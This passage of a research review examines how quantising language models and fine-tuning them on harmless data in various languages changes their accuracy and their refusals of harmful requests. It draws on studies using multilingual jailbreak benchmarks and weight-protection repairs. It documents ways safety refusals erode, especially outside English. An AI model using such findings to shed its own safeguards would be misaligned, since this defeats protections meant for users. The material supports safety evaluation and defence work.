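| Method | English | Chinese | Swahili | Yoruba | Igbo | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
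| Plain rounding, no calibration | 14% | 16% | 20% | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| GPTQ, English calibration | 13% | 29% | 34% | 28% | 66% | 73% |
| GPTQ, ten-language calibration | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% | 27% | 30% |

With English calibration, GPTQ did slightly better than plain rounding in English and worse in all nine other languages tested. Calibrating on an equal mix of all ten languages brought seven of them to between 9% and 13%. English calibration therefore explains much of the gap in this model, but not all of it, because plain rounding uses no calibration data and still hurt Hausa three times as much as English.

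Calibrating in the user's language doesn't always help. When Chimoto and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on Swahili alone, the model predicted even Swahili worse than it did after English calibration. They suggest that the Swahili sample produced too narrow a range of activations. The benefit of the mix was small on a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the model scored 50.2% with the mix and 48.9% with English calibration, each with a standard error of about one point.

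AWQ's results depended much less on the calibration language, but they are hard to compare with the original model's. AWQ appeared to lower perplexity in several African languages, by nearly a quarter in Zulu, and rounding errors are unlikely to improve a model that much.

Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, avoided the calibration problem by using NF4, which needs no sample text. The study tested two small versions each of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 at 4 bits on questions with ten options. All four models lost more accuracy in Swahili than in English, even though their Swahili accuracy was lower to begin with. The Swahili losses ranged from 5.5 to 9.9 points, while the English results ranged from a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 5.4.

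Results in other languages were less consistent. Yoruba gained a point in one model and lost 10.7 in another, but three of the four models began close to or below the 10% expected from guessing, so their scores could not fall much. The two largest losses were in languages with far more data, Russian (16.1 points in the smaller Qwen) and Arabic (11.4 points in the larger Gemma). Some scores ended far below 10%. Soualhi checked the outputs and found that these models had stopped naming any of the options, so their answers were invalid.

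### Automatic scores and human raters

Marchisio and colleagues carried out the broadest evaluation, and the only one here in which people judged quantised chatbots' answers. They quantised four Cohere models: Command R+ (103 billion weights), Command R (35 billion), and two sizes of Aya 23 (35 billion and 8 billion). They tested the Command models mainly in ten languages and the Aya models in up to 23. The tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics, translation, and whether a model replies in the language the user wants.

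Storing weights in 8 bits lowered the largest model's scores outside English by an average of 0.2%. At 4 bits, the loss was 0.9% when each group of weights had its own scale and 2.5% when each column did. Smaller models' scores generally fell more, but storing both weights and activations in 8 bits raised the 35-billion-parameter Command model's scores by 1.3% on average, excluding mathematics.

The often-quoted gap between scripts comes from the 103-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with one scale per column of weights. Across tasks other than mathematics, scores fell by an average of 0.7% in Latin-script languages and 1.9% in the others. Korean lost most, at 2.9%, and Spanish gained 0.1%, but the two sets of languages overlapped, with Italian (1.2%) losing more than Arabic (1.0%). Giving each group of weights its own scale reduced the average losses to 0.4% and 0.7%, so most of the gap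 came from unusually crude scaling. In the 8-billion-parameter Aya model at 4 bits, Latin-script languages lost 3.0% and the others 3.7%.

On mathematics, compression sometimes lowered scores more in every other language than in English. With 4-bit weights and group scales, the 35-billion-parameter Command model lost 2.2% of its score in English and an average of 12.2% in French, German and Spanish. Including Japanese and Chinese raised that average loss by less than a percentage point. In the 103-billion-parameter model compressed the same way, however, the score fell by 4.4% in English and by an average of 3.0% in the other languages.

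Cohere has not published the mix of languages in its training data, so Marchisio and colleagues used the amount of text each language has in mC4, a public collection of web text, as a substitute. In the largest model, the amount of mC4 text accounted for 24% of the variation in losses between nine languages at 8 bits and 63% at 4 bits with column scales. Three of the four languages in non-Latin scripts also have the least text in mC4, so we can't tell from this correlation whether data or script matters more.

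Fluent speakers then compared answers from the original 103-billion-parameter model and its compressed versions, without being told which was which. The prompts came from two sets of 150, one deliberately difficult and one easier. The table shows results for the 4-bit version with group scales, which had scored almost as well as the original on the automatic tests.

| Change from the original model | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | English |
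|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | −0.3% | −0.5% | −1.7% | −0.6% | −2.0% |
| Human raters, difficult prompts | −16.6% | −4.6% | −16.0% | −4.6% | −7.4% |
| Human raters, easier prompts | −9.4% | −1.4% | +2.6% | −8.0% | −10.0% |

(The automatic figure for Korean leaves out mathematics, and the one for English leaves out translation.)

The human figures measure something different from the automatic ones. They appear to follow the paper's formula for its automatic judges, which compares the compressed model's win rate with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. On that formula, a 16.6% drop means that French raters preferred the compressed model in about 42% of comparisons, not that its answers were a sixth worse. The raters noticed a difference that the automatic tests missed, but the figures don't show that those tests understated the damage fifty-fold.

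The ordering by script also largely disappeared. On difficult prompts, the average drop was 10.6% for French and Spanish and 10.3% for Japanese and Korean. On the easier prompts, English dropped more than the other four languages on average (4.1%). But these comparisons are too small to rule out a moderate difference. With 150 prompts and no ties, a win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or 8 points on the scale in the table.

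Automatic judges gave conflicting results about which languages lost more quality. In comparisons of the cruder 4-bit version with the original on the difficult prompts, the drop was larger for the two Latin-script languages when GPT-4 was the judge (31.6% against 20.2%), but larger for the other two when a reward model was the judge (23.8% against 18.7%).

None of the ten main languages is low-resource. Marchisio and colleagues expect larger losses in languages that hardly appear in the training data, but they had too few benchmarks and raters to test this.

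### Translation in 55 languages

Marie and Fujita (2025) covered many more languages by studying a single task in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*. They quantised five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, and had them translate between English and 55 languages. They scored the results with COMET, a program trained to predict human ratings of translations. COMET scores are not calibrated across languages, so they report six languages separately instead of averaging. The table gives changes in score for translation from English. GGUF is a file format popular for running models on home computers, and its quantisation method uses a sample text to estimate which weights matter most.

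| Model and method | Japanese | French | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4 bits (AWQ) | −1.9 | −1.7 | −4.6 | −5.4 | −3.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 4 bits (AWQ) | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, 2 bits (GGUF) | −2.0 | −1.6 | −6.1 | −16.2 | −17.3 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 2 bits (GGUF) | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −4.4 | −8.8 |

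At 4 bits, the smallest model lost up to about 5 points, and the largest usually lost less than one. Marie and Fujita conclude that scores fall most for the Indic languages and Zulu, and that the lower a language's score was before compression, the more it falls.

That second rule does not hold for Zulu. The Qwen3 models' losses in Zulu look modest, but their translations into it were poor to begin with, with COMET scores of 27.3 for the 1.7B model and 42.0 for the 8B. COMET can give substantial scores even to empty or untranslated output, so these scores had less room to fall than their distance from zero suggests. Llama 3.3 70B started at 67.5, so its score could fall further, and it lost more in Zulu than in any other language in the table.

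Models of the same size also differed in how much quality they lost. Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits with BitsAndBytes, lost 7.7 points when translating into English from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam, but only 0.3 from French. Qwen3 8B lost less than one point on each of the three languages. Qwen3 officially supports Bengali and Malayalam and Llama 3.1 supports neither, which suggests that exposure to a language in training helps preserve performance in it. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

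Some individual results are hard to explain by lost precision. With GGUF, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on translation from Bengali at 2 bits (70.2) than at 4 bits (68.0). Random variation in rounding errors can cause this, so a single comparison between two compressed models is weak evidence about either bit width.

### Repairing 3-bit models

The largest gaps between English and other widely spoken languages occur in small models at very low precision. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* reduced two 3-billion-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, to 3 bits using GPTQ and 128 samples of English text. It summarises the damage to perplexity as 2 to 4 times larger outside English, but the damage varied widely by language. In the Qwen model, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.35 in English, 1.6 in French and Spanish, 2.4 in Chinese and 3.5 in Korean. Dividing each language's factor by the English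 one gives ratios from 1.2 for Spanish to 3.2 for Arabic.

On translated general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the same Qwen model's accuracy fell slightly more in English (22.9 points) than in Japanese (21.4) or Korean (21.9). However, guessing earns 25% on this test, and the model lost about 58% of its advantage over guessing in English, 79% in Japanese and 88% in Korean.

| Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy before | Accuracy at 3 bits | Points lost | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
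|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 | 58% |
| Japanese | 52.1% | 30.7% | 21.4 | 79% |
| Korean | 50.0% | 28.1% | 21.9 | 88% |

The paper then tests a repair that adds a small correction to the output of each layer and leaves the compressed weights unchanged. The correction is trained separately for each language on 256 samples of text. Each language's correction adds 0.12% to the number of weights and takes under 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor. When the user's language is known, the system switches to the correction for that language.

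These corrections removed about 70% to 80% of the added perplexity in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, and 36% to 54% in French and Spanish. They recovered much less of the lost accuracy, an average of 28% in Qwen and 17% in Llama. Part of the improvement in perplexity may come from extra practice on the language rather than from undoing rounding errors, since the test text came from the same web collections as the training text.

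In a further experiment, applying the corrections to only the first half of Llama's layers improved perplexity more than applying them to every layer, but recovered less of the lost accuracy (9.5% instead of 17%). A developer who tracked only perplexity would therefore have chosen the option that recovered less accuracy.

Separate corrections for each language also had little advantage on average over one correction trained on four languages together. They recovered more of the lost perplexity for Arabic and Japanese, by 9 and 7 percentage points, but less for French, by 16. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, separate corrections recovered only 8.5% of the accuracy lost in languages other than English. All the languages in these experiments have plenty of text, so the method remains untested on languages with little training data.

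### A null result, and why the studies disagree

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*. They compressed Llama 3.3 70B with GGUF from 131 gigabytes to 38, 29 and 23, using roughly 4, 3 and 2 bits per weight. For each size they made three versions, calibrated on English, Norwegian or Malayalam text, and tested them on general questions in English and machine-translated Norwegian. Accuracy fell slightly with each reduction in size. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, no difference between the calibration languages was statistically significant.

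This is reasonable evidence that English calibration does little harm to Norwegian in a large model under this method. Llama 3.3 does not officially support Norwegian, and it made up only 0.03% of the training text of the older Llama 2, so Norwegian is underrepresented despite its similarity to English. But the significance tests compared each version only with the English-calibrated one of the same size, so they did not test the title's claim about whether Norwegian lost more than English relative to the original model. The models were also not tested in Malayalam, which is much less similar to English.

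The compression method explains part of the disagreement. GGUF reduced quality the least of the 4-bit methods that Marie and Fujita tested on the same Llama model. Translation from Zulu lost 0.6 points with GGUF and 6.2 with BitsAndBytes, while translation from French lost less than a point with either. They also found that the calibration language mattered little for GGUF at 4 bits. At 2 bits, calibrating Llama 3.1 8B on Bengali instead of English raised its score for translation into Bengali from 44.9 to 48.0. The uncompressed model had scored 75.6, so the change recovered about a tenth of the loss.

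Bit width also matters, and 8 bits appear safe for most purposes. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested whether five models could find a fact hidden in very long passages in 26 languages. With 8-bit methods, average accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original for English, other high-resource languages and low-resource languages. With 4-bit methods, accuracy fell by between 2.1 and 4.6 points in English. It fell by 4.7 points in low-resource languages with AWQ and 8.4 with BitsAndBytes, but by 14 in high-resource languages other than English with BitsAndBytes. The extra loss in languages other than English did not grow steadily as data became scarcer.

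Larger models are usually safer to compress, but not always. On the same task, BitsAndBytes lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points and raised that of Qwen 2.5 72B by 0.6. Mekala and colleagues also found no consistent disadvantage for non-Latin scripts. GPTQ at 4 bits hurt languages in those scripts slightly more, while BitsAndBytes hurt Latin-script languages more. Results for one model and method therefore don't reliably predict results for another combination, even at the same size and bit width.

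The choice of test can also hide damage. Borgersen and Goodwin forced the model to pick a valid option with the first word or word piece of its answer. This makes scoring objective, but it prevents the failure Soualhi observed, in which a compressed model stops giving valid answers. The results are also weak evidence about longer replies, where raters in Marchisio and colleagues' study noticed damage, and about refusals of harmful requests.

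## Quantisation and the refusal of harmful requests

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits can weaken its refusals even in English, but the size of the effect varies with the model, the method and the test. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used AWQ to store the weights of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B in 4 bits, and sampled the models' answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 29.8% to 42.4% in Llama 2 7B and from 9.4% to 17.9% in Gemma 7B. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit weights raised compliance in Llama 3 8B from 10.7% to 21.0%. Storing activations in 4 bits as well raised it to 25.7%.

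Other results conflict, sometimes within one study. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto used GPTQ to quantise Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but its compliance with one set of harmful requests in English rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Gemma 7B quantised with AWQ complied more often than the original on that set (8.0% against 5.4%) and slightly less often on another (8.7% against 9.3%). Some of the earlier studies reviewed in the paper report that moderate quantisation makes models harder to trick.

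### Quality scores and lost refusals

A developer may check a compressed model's quality first and test its safety only if quality has dropped. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut in English on six models with up to about 7 billion weights, comparing 45 compressed versions with a reference version of each model. It measured quality by how coherent answers were and how closely they resembled reference answers. It labelled a version a "hidden danger" if the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while quality improved or fell by no more than 2.

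Nine of the 45 versions met this definition, including seven of the 11 that used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. In the worst case, GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B by 68 points while BERTScore, one of the similarity measures, rose by 8.5. In Mistral 7B, refusals fell by 12 points and BERTScore by 0.3. GGUF was much safer at 5 or more bits per weight, where it never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, as counted by a judge model. BERTScore and refusals moved in the same direction in three of the six models and in opposite directions in the other three, so no single rule could predict one from the other.

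Rounding probably did not improve a small model's answers as much as the 8.5-point gain suggests. BERTScore may have measured something other than usefulness. If so, the result is stronger evidence against BERTScore than against quality testing in general.

Perplexity was a better guide to safety in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), although the paper describes the two as decoupled. It compared four recent quantisation methods that store both weights and activations in 4 bits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the methods ranked the same on perplexity as on accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions. But even the best of the four lost 5.1 points on the safety questions and only 2.7 on general tests. The paper's own method lost 2.5 points on the safety questions, although its perplexity was slightly worse than that of the best of the four.

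Perplexity is less useful for comparing different kinds of damage. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B until its perplexity rose from 8.3 to 13.9. Quantising the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity only to 9.0, but it increased compliance more than the noise did on all three measures.

### A test in English, Korean and Arabic

Al Hakim and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether quantisation weakens refusals more outside English. They gave chat versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B 315 harmful requests in each of three languages. The requests came from MultiJail, a collection introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). Each model answered every request three times with different random seeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. An answer counted as safe if it was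 a refusal or contained nothing harmful.

They tried five methods. GPTQ and AWQ stored weights in 4 bits. SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8() stored both weights and activations in 8 bits. FP8 and LLM.int8() are "dynamic" methods, which set the scale for activations while the model runs, whereas SmoothQuant sets it in advance. The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after 4-bit quantisation.

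| Model | Method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | GPTQ | 92.9 → 93.4 | 50.9 → 43.9 | 57.1 → 55.8 |
| Gemma 7B | AWQ | 92.9 → 93.7 | 50.9 → 45.3 | 57.1 → 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | 83.3 → 78.7 | 15.2 → 6.9 | 31.9 → 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ | 83.3 → 80.6 | 15.2 → 9.6 | 31.9 → 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GPTQ | 87.1 → 87.0 | 81.3 → 74.5 | 81.4 → 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AWQ | 87.1 → 87.7 | 81.3 → 80.2 | 81.4 → 77.6 |

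In every row, Korean and Arabic lost more points than English. In three rows, English improved while the other two languages got worse, and rescaling the scores would not change that. Some of these changes are only about a point, though, and could easily be due to chance.

The dynamic 8-bit methods did little damage. Across the three models and three languages, they changed the share of safe answers by between −3.6 and +1.7 points, and 6 of the 18 results were improvements. The average change was −0.1 points in English, −1.0 in Korean and −0.8 in Arabic.

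SmoothQuant also had small effects on Qwen, but it lowered Llama's rate of safe answers in Arabic by 5.4 points and broke Gemma. In every language, at least 98% of Gemma's answers to MultiJail were invalid, and none were unsafe. The scoring for the two other sets of harmful requests had no category for invalid answers, and Gemma received a compliance rate of 100% on both. Without such a category, a damaged model's gibberish can therefore be counted as compliance with harmful requests.

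### The same losses on four scales

Llama's results under GPTQ show how much the choice of scale can matter with real data. The table applies the four scales from the invented example to Llama and Qwen, counting every answer that is not safe as a failure.

| Loss under GPTQ | Llama, English | Llama, Korean | Llama, Arabic | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean | Qwen, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
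| Percentage points | 4.6 | 8.4 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Share of starting rate | 5% | 55% | 52% | 0.1% | 8% | 11% |
| Growth in failures | 1.27 times | 1.10 times | 1.24 times | 1.01 times | 1.36 times | 1.49 times |
| Log-odds | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Llama was much more fragile in Korean and Arabic than in English on three of the scales, but English was the most fragile when measured by growth in failures. Korean could hardly have ranked as more fragile than English on this last scale, because 85% of the original model's Korean answers were already failures. Even if every answer had become a failure, the number of failures would have risen to only 1.18 times the original.

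Qwen is a cleaner test because its three languages started close together, at 87%, 81% and 81%. On all four scales, it lost more in Korean and Arabic than in English. The extra loss was 6.7 points in Korean and 9.0 in Arabic. If we treat the before and after rates as independent samples of 315 answers, each of these differences has a standard error of about 4.2 points. This estimate is cautious because the study reused the same prompts and collected three answers to each. The Arabic result is therefore fairly strong and the Korean one suggestive.

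Compression also left Qwen's general quality in English intact. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary English instructions, a judge preferred the compressed model's answers to those of an older model 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% before GPTQ. A developer who ran only AlpacaEval and the English MultiJail prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

### When refusals turn into gibberish

The share of safe answers can fall without the share of harmful answers rising. The next table shows what replaced the safe answers under GPTQ, as percentages of all answers.

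| Model and language | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 16.0 → 19.2 | 0.3 → 1.6 |
| Llama, Korean | 26.3 → 20.5 | 58.1 → 72.2 |
| Llama, Arabic | 21.4 → 15.2 | 46.0 → 68.8 |
| Qwen, English | 12.5 → 12.7 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| Qwen, Korean | 10.5 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 11.5 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 11.3 → 14.4 | 7.2 → 13.2 |

In Llama, harmful answers became more common only in English. They became rarer in Korean and Arabic because the model produced much more gibberish. Measured by compliance rate, English was the most fragile of the three languages.

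The original Llama model already gave invalid answers to about half of the requests in Korean and Arabic, neither of which it officially supports. The prompts did not cause this, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave invalid answers to fewer than 2% of the same Korean and Arabic prompts in the 2023 study. Lost fluency is a likely reason for the increase after compression. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* found that perplexity rose much more in Korean and Arabic than in English, though in smaller models at 3 bits.

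Excluding invalid answers, the safe share of Llama's answers fell from 84% to 80% in English, 37% to 25% in Korean and 60% to 50% in Arabic, or by 0.24, 0.55 and 0.39 in log-odds. Refusals still weakened more outside English, but the gap with English is about half as large for Korean and a quarter as large for Arabic as when invalid answers count as failures. This comparison is imperfect because the two versions of the model may give valid answers to different requests.

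Qwen's harmful answers rose by about 3 points in both Korean and Arabic, which accounts for about half of the drop in safe answers in Korean and a third in Arabic. They rose by 0.2 points in English. In a test of this size, a 3-point difference could be due to chance. The largest rise in harmful answers was in Gemma's Korean, from 40.8% to 46.6% under GPTQ, while its harmful answers in English and Arabic fell slightly. The study's evidence that 4-bit models behave less reliably in Korean and Arabic is therefore stronger than its evidence that they become more dangerous in those languages.

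### Protecting safety-critical weights

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested a repair, which leaves the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and quantises the rest. They score each weight w as follows:

SafeScore(w) = I_safe(w) − β · I_general(w)

I is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, calculated on 128 examples. Squaring removes the sign, so I is large if moving the weight in either direction would quickly change the loss. I_safe uses harmful requests and I_general uses ordinary instructions, both in English. The constant β sets how much a weight's importance for ordinary instructions counts against it, and is 1 in the main experiments.

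For example, a weight with an I_safe of 0.9 and an I_general of 0.2 scores 0.7. Another with the same I_safe but an I_general of 1.5 scores −0.6, so the method is less likely to protect it, even though it matters just as much for harmful requests. The method then adds a similar score for social bias and keeps the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits. AWQ stores the rest in 4 bits.

In English, Llama's share of safe answers rose from 83.3% in the uncompressed model to 90.3%. It rose from 15.2% to 66.1% in Korean and from 31.9% to 89.1% in Arabic. Qwen's share rose by about 8 points, to 90.1% in Korean and 89.1% in Arabic. Gemma's rose by 3.6 points in Korean and 5.3 in Arabic.

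Protecting weights cannot by itself explain these gains. Protecting every weight would leave the original model, which gave safe answers only 15.2% of the time in Korean. The improvement must come from rounding the other weights or from some difference between the test runs. The repair's scoring formula does not aim to make the model safer than the original, although quantisation can be used to improve safety. *Q-realign* (2026), for example, adjusts quantisation settings to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened.

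The size of the gain is also puzzling, because rounding weights should not make a model better at Korean. The original Llama gave intelligible answers to only about 42% of Korean requests, but the repaired model gave safe, and therefore intelligible, answers to 66%. The repaired model may have given more short stock refusals, perhaps in English, which the judge would probably have counted as safe. Separating its other answers into unsafe and invalid would help to test this, but the study does so only for the ordinary quantised models.

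The study does not test for over-refusal either. The repaired models scored higher than the originals on AlpacaEval, by margins from slight to clear, so they were not refusing ordinary English instructions wholesale. But AlpacaEval is not designed to test harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the study does not include a Korean or Arabic version. Llama's 89% in Arabic could therefore come partly from refusing almost everything.

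If the gains are real, they suggest that English data can identify weights that affect safety in other languages. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result from pruning, where removing weights tied to harmful output reduced harmful answers in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. But to show that the scoring formula caused the gains in Llama, researchers would need to compare it with protecting a random 60% of weights in the same languages.

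The repair also uses a lot of memory. Keeping 60% of weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight, more than the 8-bit methods that already preserved most refusals. A version that keeps only 20% of weights at 16 bits averages 6.4 bits and did about as well on harmful requests in English, but the study reports no results for it in Korean or Arabic.

### The missing test in low-resource languages

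Neither Korean nor Arabic is a low-resource language. Korean is in resource class 4 and Arabic is in class 5, alongside English. The 2023 study that introduced MultiJail calls both languages medium-resource. MultiJail also contains prompts in low-resource languages, but Al Hakim and colleagues did not use them. They warn that models with more than 8 billion weights may behave differently.

No published study appears to have measured refusals before and after quantisation in a low-resource language. One researcher has proposed such a test on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The proposal, *quantization and the multilingual safety gap*, would compare two models at 16 and 4 bits and check whether any loss is specific to safety or part of a general decline in that language. The software works, but the researcher still needs computing power for the full experiments.

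Such a test would need to count invalid answers separately. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found low compliance in Swahili among small models without official multilingual support, and attributed it mainly to their inability to write coherent Swahili.

Whether prompts are translated may also matter. Soualhi tested four 4-bit models on everyday reasoning in Swahili. Each model lost at most one point on questions originally written in Swahili, but between 1.0 and 11.7 points on questions translated into it. MultiJail's non-English prompts are translations, so a test based on them could overstate how much quantisation weakens the refusal of harmful requests that Swahili speakers write themselves.

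## Fine-tuning on harmless data in different languages

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, even when the data contain nothing harmful. For example, a company might fine-tune a chatbot on its own customer-service replies and find that it refuses fewer harmful requests afterwards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an early report of this effect, found it in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B after they were fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers.

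### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at an old one, in this case refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new data, but its objective includes nothing to keep the loss on refusals low. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after being fine-tuned on mathematics problems, sentences labelled by sentiment, or computer code.

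The slope term from the theory of rare groups shows when this should happen. A training step changes the weights by −η·g_new, where g_new is the gradient of the loss on the new data and η is the learning rate. The loss on refusals therefore changes by approximately

−η (g_refusal · g_new)

The change in refusal loss is positive, meaning that refusals get worse, whenever the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. The content of the new data matters only through its gradient. Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_refusal = (0, 1), g_new = (3, −1) and η = 0.1. The step is (−0.3, 0.1), which lowers the loss on the new data by 1.0 and raises the loss on refusals by 0.1.

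One remedy that Alssum and colleagues tested removes the conflicting part of the gradient before each step. In the example, it changes g_new to (3, 0). The step still lowers the loss on the new data by 0.9 and, to a first approximation, doesn't affect refusals. The remedy that worked best stores some harmful requests along with the scores that the original model gave each possible next word. It then penalises the fine-tuned model for deviating from those scores.

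Each language has its own refusal gradient, so fine-tuning on a dataset can weaken refusals in Hindi but not in English, or the reverse. A safeguard calculated from English refusals would protect Hindi refusals only to the extent that the two gradients align.

### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction:

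W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. With r set to 16, B has 2,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 2,000 columns. Together they contain 64,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. The rank of the correction, r, limits how varied the changes to W can be, and the ratio α/r scales their size.

Training so few numbers can still alter every weight in W, because the product BA has as many entries as W.

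### The same thousand examples in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues used LoRA to test whether the language of harmless fine-tuning data affects safety. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 English instructions with answers, and checked by hand that none involved harmful topics. Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

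They fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, two each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They trained a separate copy of each model for each language, using three random seeds and either one or three passes through the data, which produced 324 fine-tuned models. The 6 originals and 27 models trained at a gentler setting bring the total to 357.

They tested each fine-tuned model on 440 harmful requests covering 44 topics, both in English and in the language of the fine-tuning data (the tuning language). Native speakers corrected the translated requests. For tests outside English, a program translated the answers into English before a judge model classified them as compliant or not.

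The table gives compliance rates, in percent, for the smallest model of each family after one pass. "Gentle" means an α/r of 2, and "strong" means an α/r of 8, which is the setting used in the main experiments.

| Model | Tuning language | English: before | Gentle | Strong | Tuning language: before | Gentle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
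| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
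| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples more than doubled Gemma's compliance in all three languages but made Qwen comply less often. With 440 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the largest changes are too big to be due to chance.

In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning on Hindi raised compliance with English requests more than fine-tuning on English did. Safety damage in one language tends to spread to others, which suggests that languages share some of the mechanisms behind refusals.

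The larger models changed less, but testing only in English could miss the change entirely. In Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuning on English hardly affected compliance with harmful English requests, and fine-tuning on other languages generally lowered it. Yet the copy fine-tuned on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model did. Llama 3.2 3B complied with more harmful English requests whatever the tuning language. On requests in the tuning language, its compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

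Hawkins and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on models with 8 and 14 billion weights, using English and Hindi at the gentle setting. Qwen models again complied less after fine-tuning, but Llama 3.1 8B complied more with English requests, and English data raised this compliance more than Hindi data did. Fine-tuning on another language therefore doesn't always increase compliance with English requests more than fine-tuning on English does.

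General ability did not reliably predict safety either. On a shortened general-knowledge test, the versions of Gemma 3 1B that complied more with harmful requests tended to score higher, whereas Llama 3.2 1B's scores fell as compliance rose.

### Which language changed most?

In about two-thirds of cases, fine-tuning on another language changed compliance in that language by a larger factor than fine-tuning on English changed compliance in English. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning in other languages typically has a larger effect, whether it raises or lowers compliance.

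The comparison uses ratios, which make rises from a low starting point look large. Gemma's compliance grew by a factor of 2.5 in Hindi and 2.2 in English, but the rise was smaller in Hindi when measured in percentage points (25 against 35) or log-odds (1.29 against 1.48). Compliance rose more in Portuguese than in English on all three measures (a factor of 3.4, 43 percentage points and 1.95 in log-odds).

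The comparison also changes both the fine-tuning language and the test language, because the Hindi result comes from a model fine-tuned on Hindi and the English result from a model fine-tuned on English. Comparing results within a row of the table avoids this, because each row shows the same fine-tuned model tested in both languages.

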